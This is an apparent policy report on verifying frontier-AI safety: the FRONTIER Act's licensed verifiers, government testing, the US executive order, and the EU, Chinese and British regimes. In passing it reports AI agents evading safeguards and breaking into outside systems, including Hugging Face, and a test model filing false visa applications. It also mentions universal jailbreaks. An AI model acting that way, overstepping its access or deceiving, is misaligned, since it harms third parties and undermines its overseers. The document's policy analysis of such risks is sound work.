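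Other supporters praised the July bill but asked for changes. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it still had flaws he wanted fixed. AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage founded, wanted clearer audit provisions. After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

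On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

Under the July text a developer picks its own IVO, and an obvious worry is that it will pick an undemanding one. The market would be tiny. If six very large developers shared three IVOs equally, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would cost it roughly half its income. Even an honest verifier in that position might hesitate to call a flagship model's safeguards inadequate. The same worry arises in finance, where companies choose and pay their own auditors.

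The bill's main defence is the licence. To get one, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods that the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security finds adequate. More usefully, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. The verifier can avoid this by showing that it reported the defect and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to carry it out.

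This rule gives IVOs a good incentive, because an IVO that fears for its licence is safer reporting a problem than staying quiet. The bigger risk may be that verifiers protect themselves with long lists of trivial defects. But the rule only works if somebody finds out when an IVO was wrong.

A verifier's record of catastrophes will rarely show whether it is lenient. Suppose a good verifier's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the good verifier has a 99% chance of a clean record (0.999^10), but the lenient one has a 90% chance (0.99^10). It would take about 69 years before the lenient verifier's clients were more likely than not to have caused a catastrophe. Counting crashes might work for self-driving cars, but the government has to judge AI verifiers by inspecting their work.

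The July bill does allow this, because the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". If officials ordered these assessments at random and used a different IVO, a lenient verifier would risk a competitor finding what it had missed. This power is probably the best safeguard in the bill, though officials don't have to use it and the sponsors say little about it in their summary.

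The annual report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would be a weaker check. It would cover how many independent verification organisations exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are of the AI industry. It could show that one firm had all the clients. But the office would not have to test whether any assessment was right, and it could only recommend changes.

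Lawsuits would add almost no accountability. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and could recover nothing from the IVO for property damage alone. There is a decent argument for some protection, since few firms would accept this work if one mistake could bring a billion-dollar claim. But the immunity is hard to reconcile with the case that Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, makes for verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", because an IVO that was merely careless could lose only its licence.

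Having the government assign the verifier, as California's AB 1 would do with its evaluators, addresses the problem more directly, because a developer that can't choose its IVO can't reward a lenient one with repeat business. But assignment also removes much of the competition for developers' business from the regulatory market. Fathom welcomed the July bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers, but under assignment they would have to compete for the government's approval instead. That could produce better work if officials can tell good assessments from bad ones, but otherwise they may assign verifiers based on price or political convenience.

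### Can anyone measure "acceptable"?

The IVO must decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

This definition permits some alarming results if it is read as a comparison of expected values. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and could cause a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of damage. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, so a model with a one-in-twelve chance would pass, even if another $1 million of safeguards could cut that chance to one in a thousand. A more sensible test would be whether an extra precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which here is about $8 billion. The definition also favours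 the most commercially promising models, because it allows more risk when the expected benefits are larger.

Safety testers also have no special skill in forecasting a model's economic benefits, and the bill doesn't specify whether the developer's profits count as benefits. Estimates of the danger could differ enormously. If one IVO put the chance of that $100 billion catastrophe at 1 in 20 and another put it at 1 in 10,000, the expected losses would be $5 billion and $10 million. A model with $1 billion in expected benefits would fail with the first IVO and pass with the second. Since each IVO proposes its own metrics when it applies for a licence, a developer free to choose its IVO could pick one whose metrics favour its model.

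Supporters see verifiers' freedom to choose their methods as the point of the system. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that verifiers make the framework adaptive "in a way static rules never could". The bill requires each IVO to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and the Under Secretary must withdraw the licence of an IVO whose methods have become obsolete. Officials must also set minimum requirements for assessments, which they could use to narrow the differences between IVOs or to demand reasonable precautions whatever a model's expected benefits. That would help, but it would bring back some of the fixed rules that the system is supposed to avoid.

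An IVO's work could be valuable even if its overall verdict isn't worth much, because each report must list specific failures and weaknesses and recommend remedies. An assessor can show that a known trick gets past a model's refusals, or that a company tests less thoroughly than the IVO's other clients, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. A second assessor can check these findings more easily than a claim that benefits exceed risks. The Illinois auditor doesn't have to provide as much.

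All of this depends on the office that grants the licences. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the June draft authorized $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 for the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The July bill leaves out the center, the money and the hiring powers. Instead, the Secretary of Commerce will appoint an Under Secretary, who must write rules for frameworks, IVOs and model changes within 180 days of enactment, so any delay in filling the post would leave less time to write them. Developers' registration fees may cover only the cost of running the register.

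An understaffed office would struggle to judge applicants' methods or repeat their assessments, and delays in licensing would benefit the companies being assessed. Their duty to hire an IVO starts only a year after the first suitable one gets its licence, and the first report could take another six months. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never start. The July bill sets no such delay for displacing state law, so AVERI asked that state rules stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

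## The case for testing by governments, and what Europe, China and Britain do

A licensed verifier would still depend on fees from the companies it judges. A government could remove that dependence by employing the examiners itself. They would run their own tests to check, for example, a developer's claim that its model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons, instead of relying on tests the developer had designed, run and summarised.

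Several governments already do some testing. American and British officials test models that developers volunteer. The European Union can test a model even if its developer hasn't volunteered it. Chinese officials examine AI services before the public may use them, but they look for quite different things.

### Why officials might do it better

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. She argues that the government could assess so few labs faster and more independently than a private industry that would first have to be built. One public team could also run the same tests on every model, which would make companies' results easier to compare than if each private verifier used its own metrics.

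Officials can also use secret knowledge. If a model describes how to make a nerve agent, an ordinary chemist can tell whether the reactions look plausible, but perhaps only someone who has read the files of old weapons programmes knows which step those programmes failed at. A model that solves that step is far more dangerous than one that repeats a textbook, yet a public test might give both the same score. The government can't easily share this knowledge with a private auditor, because a list of the questions that matter would help someone build the weapon.

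OpenAI's framework lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the things that no private company can replicate. Khan sees this as a reason for officials to do the evaluations themselves, while OpenAI wants developers to help work out the methods. But Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use the intelligence don't yet exist in usable form, and that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence was.

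Another argument for government testing is that official testers earn the same salary whether a model does well or badly. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because American and British officials also run tests, but those tests are the main exception.

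The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to check developers' safety claims itself at first, then gradually hand the work over to approved private firms. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent private market does not exist yet and will take time to develop. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's assessments, the government's checks could begin before any private verifier qualified for a licence.

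### Staff, speed, politics and secrecy

Governments may not pay for enough testers. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

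By a rough estimate, $10 million would not pay for thorough tests of every major model. If five developers each release a major model every two months, the centre has 30 models a year to test. If a thorough test takes a team of 15 people 20 working days, the centre needs three teams, or 45 people. At $300,000 per person for pay and overheads, $10 million covers 33 people and leaves nothing for computing.

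More money would mostly solve this. Britain's level of funding, about $80 million a year, is small compared with the $10 billion a company must spend on AI development over three years to fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In June a House committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Hiring is harder to fix than the budget because people who can test frontier models can also get jobs building them.

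A short-staffed examiner will be slow, so it will either delay releases or fail to finish testing before them. OpenAI's framework would make evaluation by the centre compulsory before release, but Khan points out that a developer could go ahead if the centre ran out of time, and that the centre could not block a release anyway. If the agency were underfunded, models would therefore be released by default before their evaluation was finished. Officials could start earlier, while a model is still in training, but the company would then change the version they had tested.

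Testing before release can also come too late. MLex (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents got round safeguards and reached outside computer systems while the company was testing them. A government that examines a model only in the month before release will miss such accidents, as well as dangers that appear only once people start using the model. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford says that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough", and wants harmful events to be reported too. The objection is therefore a good one against relying on a single test, but weaker against giving officials access throughout.

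The most serious objection to government testing is political control, and recent American experience supports it. The director of the US testing centre was out within days of his appointment in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce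 Department.

Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right. A president who wants American companies to beat China in AI has a reason to dislike a bad test result a week before a launch, much as the company does. A government tester also can't take its work to another client. Congress could protect the testers by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish its findings, but it has not yet done so.

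The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. This would keep the government's knowledge while putting some distance between the assessors and the government. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement protects well against commercial pressure but less well against political pressure, because the centres depend on government contracts.

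Some secrecy is unavoidable, for the same reason that a company can't publish its pathogen tests. But if officials publish nothing, the public has to take the government's word instead of the company's. Officials could disclose which models they tested, for how long, with what access, and whether the results agreed with the developer's, without publishing any of the models' dangerous answers.

### The American order of June 2026

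The present federal arrangement grew out of one model, Anthropic's Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Anthropic gave a restricted group access to it in April 2026. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explored government review of models before release, the first time it had done so under this administration. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of a process in which companies release models "after they've been proven safe".

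President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it that day. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had already invited top AI executives. Trump said he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), which adds that the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped them.

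Trump signed a nearly identical order privately on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found two notable differences. The signed order let the government have a model for up to 30 days before its release to other partners, down from 90 in the May draft. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to consult. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the signing a minor win for the tech industry but said the fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory remained.

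The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up the following process:

- Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are over the threshold.
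- A developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence or permit. The benchmarks measure only hacking ability, so they would not check the claim about biological weapons. Checking that claim would be the job of the testing centre, whose separate agreements with developers cover national security more broadly.

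The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that developers may not know in advance whether their model is over a classified threshold, and that foreign companies may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. The NSA's work gathering intelligence from foreign computer systems makes it an expert tester of models that find software flaws, but also a slightly awkward one, because it has its own uses for such models.

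Agencies met their 1 August deadline to design the framework, but the White House then refused to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Lawmakers attacked an "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Later in August the NSA's deputy director would not tell reporters which companies were taking part, although the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

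CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same in mid-October. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and asks which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. While the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a participating company passed any tests.

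Voluntary arrangements can also become more binding without a new law. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed false visa applications with the State Department, a White House task force announced that telling the government about such incidents was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the task force named no penalty or means of enforcement. A company would be unwise to ignore such an instruction from a government that buys its products, but a later White House could quickly drop it.

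### Bills to make testing compulsory

U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which has long experience of weapons research and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights.

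The department would attack each model with methods at least as strong as those it expected real attackers to use, and would give the developer a formal report. It would look for loss of control, "scheming behaviour", uses as a weapon, and threats to competition and civil liberties. Where feasible, it would use independent assessors and blind tests. A developer that released a model without taking part, even by publishing its weights for anyone to download, would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

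The penalty is severe, but the bill doesn't set a score that models must reach. According to Biometric Update, the ban on release applies to developers that don't comply with the programme, so a company that handed over its model, did badly and released it anyway would apparently break no rule. The sponsors treat the tests as a way to learn what permanent rules should look like. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for lasting oversight, which could include licensing. The bill would also require the department to develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), up to nationalisation. MIRI, a research institute that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, supports this in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, but many other people will see it as a reason to vote against the bill.

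Hawley supported Trump's order in June and said he would make the monitoring mandatory. Anthropic has proposed going further than the order or the bill. Khan describes its June framework as a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

The accidents of summer 2026 brought in more support. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders (ARI 2026). The signatories want the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. They also want compulsory independent audits, with models examined both before companies use them internally and before release.

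On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the newest proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. These provisions resemble those of the FRONTIER Act, which also includes emergency orders. The biggest difference is over state law. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so Illinois could keep its audits and California could pass something stricter.

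Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes", but the sponsors did not say in their announcement whether the outsiders would be government officials or private firms. They are still asking experts for comments on the text.

### The European Union's mixture

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them by state-of-the-art methods, including attacks designed to make the models misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. As CSIS notes, the text of the Act does not require outside evaluation. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller ones.

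Outsiders come in through the Code of Practice, a document from July 2025 that companies can sign as a way of showing that they comply. Its safety chapter covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories promise that, besides their own tests, "adequately qualified" independent evaluators will test the model for these risks. There are two exceptions:

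- The company can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process for the risk in question.
- The company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The similar-model exception is sensible for a small update. It should rarely apply to a company's most powerful new model, since the company has to show that the model scores no higher on relevant tests than the older one and has no other feature likely to make it more dangerous. The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse. Few organisations can do this work, and a company that dislikes the candidates might decide that none is qualified. It would have to justify that decision in the model report that signatories send to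 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office would then have a chance to object, which no American state has.

A company can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office that it does so by other adequate means, but it has made no promise about outside evaluators.

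The AI Office also has legal powers over every such developer, including those that did not sign. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its programming interface, or to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or can restrict or withdraw the model.

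The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Europe's AI Office can test models itself, but it doesn't have to test any particular one, and developers don't need its approval before release. In the biological-weapons case, the office would normally read the company's own results and perhaps an outsider's, and would run its own tests only if something looked wrong. How well this works depends on whether the office has people who can tell from a report that a test was weak.

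The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. These powers are now four months old, and outsiders may learn of the AI Office's early requests for documents late or never, because the office doesn't have to announce them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", which would mostly postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. The proposal left the evaluation duties for the largest models in place. It would also give the AI Office sole charge of many applications that a company builds on its own model, adding to the work of the same testers.

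### China approves services for their content

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before launching the service.

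The company does the first assessment itself or hires an outside firm. A technical standard from February 2024, which a similar national standard has since replaced, lists 31 risks under five headings: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliability in sensitive fields such as medicine. The tests work by sampling:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
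|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | It refuses at most 5% |

Officials then test the service themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they asked companies' models batches of questions, many about political subjects and President Xi Jinping. So Chinese developers face an outside check that they have a real chance of failing.

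But it is the wrong kind of check for catastrophic risk. A censor cares about what a service usually tells ordinary users, so may tolerate a pass rate of 90%. That rate would not stop someone seeking a pathogen recipe, who could ask again after a refusal.

The two kinds of test also treat refusals differently. A service can pass a content test because a filter catches forbidden words, even though the underlying model can still answer. A tester worried about weapons removes the filter and the refusals to find out what the model can do, because a thief or a clever user might remove them too. This matters particularly in China, where companies often publish their models' weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

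The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't cover an accident inside a laboratory. Chinese officials know about these dangers. The September 2025 version of the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and doesn't require companies to submit to tests. China's experience shows other countries that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before launch without halting its industry, although testing each one for catastrophic risk would take much longer.

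### Britain, South Korea and the Paris Call

Britain probably has the strongest government testers, but no law requires developers to let them test models. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models under agreements with developers, sometimes before release. It examines whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons or hacking, whether humans could lose control of them, and how strong their safeguards are.

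The institute's published work shows how much competent officials can add to a company's claim that its safeguards are "robust". In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's refusals across a range of dangerous questions, in every system it had tested. It also reported that its experts needed minutes to find one in one model, but hours in another released six months later.

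But the institute can't demand access to a model or stop a release. It also depends on the US government, since most of the models it wants to test are American. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Conner's question about sharing models with foreign governments therefore matters a good deal to Britain.

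The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the plan in vaguer words. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Making the institute's access compulsory might lose it some goodwill, because companies now voluntarily show it things that a lawyer would withhold from a regulator. But while access is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can refuse, and the institute cannot compel it to cooperate.

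South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks and to send the results to the science ministry. It does not require anyone outside the company to check the results first. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is weaker still. According to The Next Web, signatories including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

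### Where each jurisdiction stands

The table places each jurisdiction on the ladder of checks and separates what the law requires from what happens by agreement.

| Jurisdiction | Rung the law requires | Who checks | Checks beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | None | Nobody has to | Voluntary government testing by CAISSI and the NSA |
| California and New York | Compulsory disclosure | Nobody routinely | Developers may hire evaluators and must disclose their role |
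| Illinois, from 2028 | Compliance audit | An auditor the developer hires | None required |
| European Union | Compulsory disclosure, mainly to the regulator | The AI Office, which may also test the model | Outside evaluation by signatories of the Code, with two exceptions |
| China | Approval before release, for content | The internet regulator | Guidance on catastrophic risk |
| Britain | None | Nobody has to | Voluntary government testing by the AI Security Institute |
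| South Korea | Compulsory disclosure to the ministry | The ministry receives the results | None required |

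## The case against going beyond disclosure

Opponents of verification mandates want lawmakers to stop at disclosure, or at voluntary promises. The libertarian Cato Institute explained the appeal of disclosure in its review of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. A law that makes a company study its model and publish its plans also creates a record. If something goes wrong, officials can use that record to work out whether the company was negligent or the accident was unforeseeable. Until then, the company can manage its risks as it sees fit, and nobody has to agree in advance on what a safe model is.

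John Bailey makes a similar case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The White House prefers voluntary commitments, and in October it and some of the leading companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Juan Londoño, a Cato analyst, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) as a step towards self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions open.

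The weakness of disclosure is that developers write the records themselves, and officials will mostly read them after an accident. The case for stopping at disclosure therefore depends on whether outside checks would do more harm than good.

### No agreed standards to audit against

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but nobody has written an accepted set for the safety of frontier models. The lack of standards was the trade associations' main complaint about the bill, and Bos of NetChoice warned that companies could face penalties of up to $3 million for breaking a rule they couldn't follow. NetChoice (2026) repeated the complaint when it asked Governor Pritzker for a veto.

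Bos also objected to the bill's undefined terms. She said it banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk without specifying whether a 0.1% chance was unreasonable, or 0.01%. An auditor could only pretend to apply such a rule, making the audit "theater".

Other trade groups asked Illinois to wait. CCIA (2026) wanted a study first, as in Virginia and Connecticut, to find out whether qualified auditors exist, what standards they would use, how to keep their work consistent and whether they need a licence. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wanted to see how the California and New York laws turned out, and noted that Colorado had to revise its own AI law after trouble putting it into practice.

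How convincing Bos's objection is depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor checking whether a company tested the version it released needs the logs and the expertise to understand them, but doesn't need a theory of acceptable risk. The Illinois auditor checks the duties in Section 10, which don't include the ban on unreasonable risk that Bos described. Her objection fits the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers (IVOs) much better, because they must judge whether a company's precautions are "acceptable".

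The skills needed for a compliance audit are split between different kinds of organisation. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, note that large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written set of controls, while specialised AI labs know how to test models. But the accountants lack expertise in frontier models, and the labs don't normally certify compliance. Many of the labs also have research relationships with the companies they would examine.

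The opponents are right that the Illinois deadline is rigid. The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire an IVO doesn't start until the first suitable licence is granted, but the Illinois duty starts in January 2028 even if the available auditors are poor. A company that searched honestly and found nobody qualified would have to hire someone unqualified or break the law. Illinois could allow an extension after a documented search, although a company that disliked the available auditors could abuse it.

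But waiting for a mature profession could take a very long time. Few firms will train auditors before anyone has to buy an audit, so each new study might well find that there still aren't enough auditors. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that a mature understanding of how to manage AI risks in general could easily take decades, and recommended that companies publish rough commitments early and improve them through use. Malackowski and Malackowski expect an assurance profession to form around AI as one did around American companies after the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. They co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if that happened.

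### Preserving bad methods

A mandate could also keep today's methods in use after researchers have found better ones. Londoño warned in May against rigid rules that could smother a technology before people understand its benefits. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave a similar reason for proposing disclosure rules without detailed prescriptions. The company saw transparency as an interim step while others developed standards and evaluation methods, which it thought could take months or years. Anthropic later supported the Illinois audits.

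Requiring verification can lock in bad testing methods. A law that defined safety testing as putting questions to a chatbot would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they acted without anyone asking them to. Even if the statute names no methods, auditors can end up preserving bad ones, because an auditor who tries a new method is easier to blame when something goes wrong than one who uses the same checklist as everyone else.

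In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues compare two ways of writing safety requirements. A specific rule, such as a fixed testing protocol, is easier to enforce but goes out of date and encourages box-ticking. A broad principle, such as "frontier AI should be safe and secure", lasts longer but leaves companies unsure what they must do. They recommend starting with principles and probably adding more specific rules over time. They also want regulators to watch closely how companies apply the principles, which a disclosure-only law doesn't provide for.

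The Illinois act avoids much of this problem by prescribing no test, and companies review their frameworks every year. The Foundation for American Innovation supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it licenses the people who do the judging instead of writing technical standards into law. An expiry date also protects against outdated rules, and most of the June draft's main provisions would have lapsed after three years. Cato said the expiry date was perhaps its greatest concern about the draft, because a new Congress could let the whole system lapse. Opponents can reasonably ask for flexible rules or for stable ones, but the two requests are in some tension.

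### What an audit would cost

Bos argued that money developers spend on compliance can't go to capabilities or safety research, and that startups would suffer more than large incumbents. In its comparison of the California and New York bills, CCIA said that mandatory audits would add inflexible costs without improving safety. It also said that the EU's Code of Practice lets companies choose internal assessments, which is only partly right because companies are expected to get outside evaluation under the Code except in two narrow cases.

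No Illinois audit has taken place, so any estimate of the cost is a guess. If 12 auditors worked for six months, each billed at $600,000 a year, they would cost $3.6 million. If the developer's own staff spent another $1.4 million worth of time answering questions and finding records, the total would be $5 million.

At the law's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the audit would cost a company 1% of revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.01% for the same audit, although it would probably need a bigger one. So Bos is right that the cost would burden smaller companies more, but the startups she wants to protect would be exempt. A company could avoid the cost only by staying below the threshold, which few investors would want.

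The FRONTIER Act's continuous assessments would cost more. If an IVO kept 40 people on one developer all year at the same rate, the assessment would cost $24 million. Developers in that tier spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year, so the assessment would equal roughly 0.7% of their annual AI spending.

Incumbents could gain more from influencing the standards than from the burden that audit costs place on smaller rivals. Cato worries that AI companies could capture the licensing of verifiers and shape the criteria to suit themselves. A large developer might persuade officials to model the criteria on its own safety programme, so that smaller rivals would have to set up a similar department and produce similar documents. Companies can also influence disclosure laws, but a licensing office gives them one obvious place to lobby.

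### Secrets and model weights

To check a safety claim properly, outsiders need access to things a developer guards closely, such as unredacted records and computer systems. A thief who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. A rival could profit from the training methods alone, and an auditor with several clients would learn secrets from all of them.

The risk depends heavily on what the auditor examines. A compliance auditor can read test logs on the developer's premises without accessing the weights. An outside tester can send the model questions on the developer's computers. Even research on the model's internals doesn't require the auditor to take a copy off-site. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that legislators added protections for proprietary information during the bill's passage. The final act lets developers control where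 auditors read sensitive material and whether they copy it.

If 1,000 employees can already read a developer's safety records, twelve auditors would raise the number of readers by about 1%. But an audit firm that kept files from four developers on its own network would be a very attractive target for spies, which is a good reason to keep the records with the developer. Restrictions can also weaken an audit, because an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare thousands of results or defend a finding that the company disputes.

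### Foreign rivals and federal power

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) distinguishes between regulating domestic use of AI, which Koonin considers broadly feasible, and regulating the development of more capable models. He argues that the usual tools of regulation are weaker for development because it is a global race, and governments can't easily make a foreign laboratory follow their rules. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* makes the cruder argument that strict regulation like that in Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill would give China the lead.

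This is a weak objection to the Illinois audit. The audit is annual, and developers don't have to wait for it before releasing a model. It could slow a developer down by distracting its engineers, but at the costs estimated above, the effect on the race with China would be tiny.

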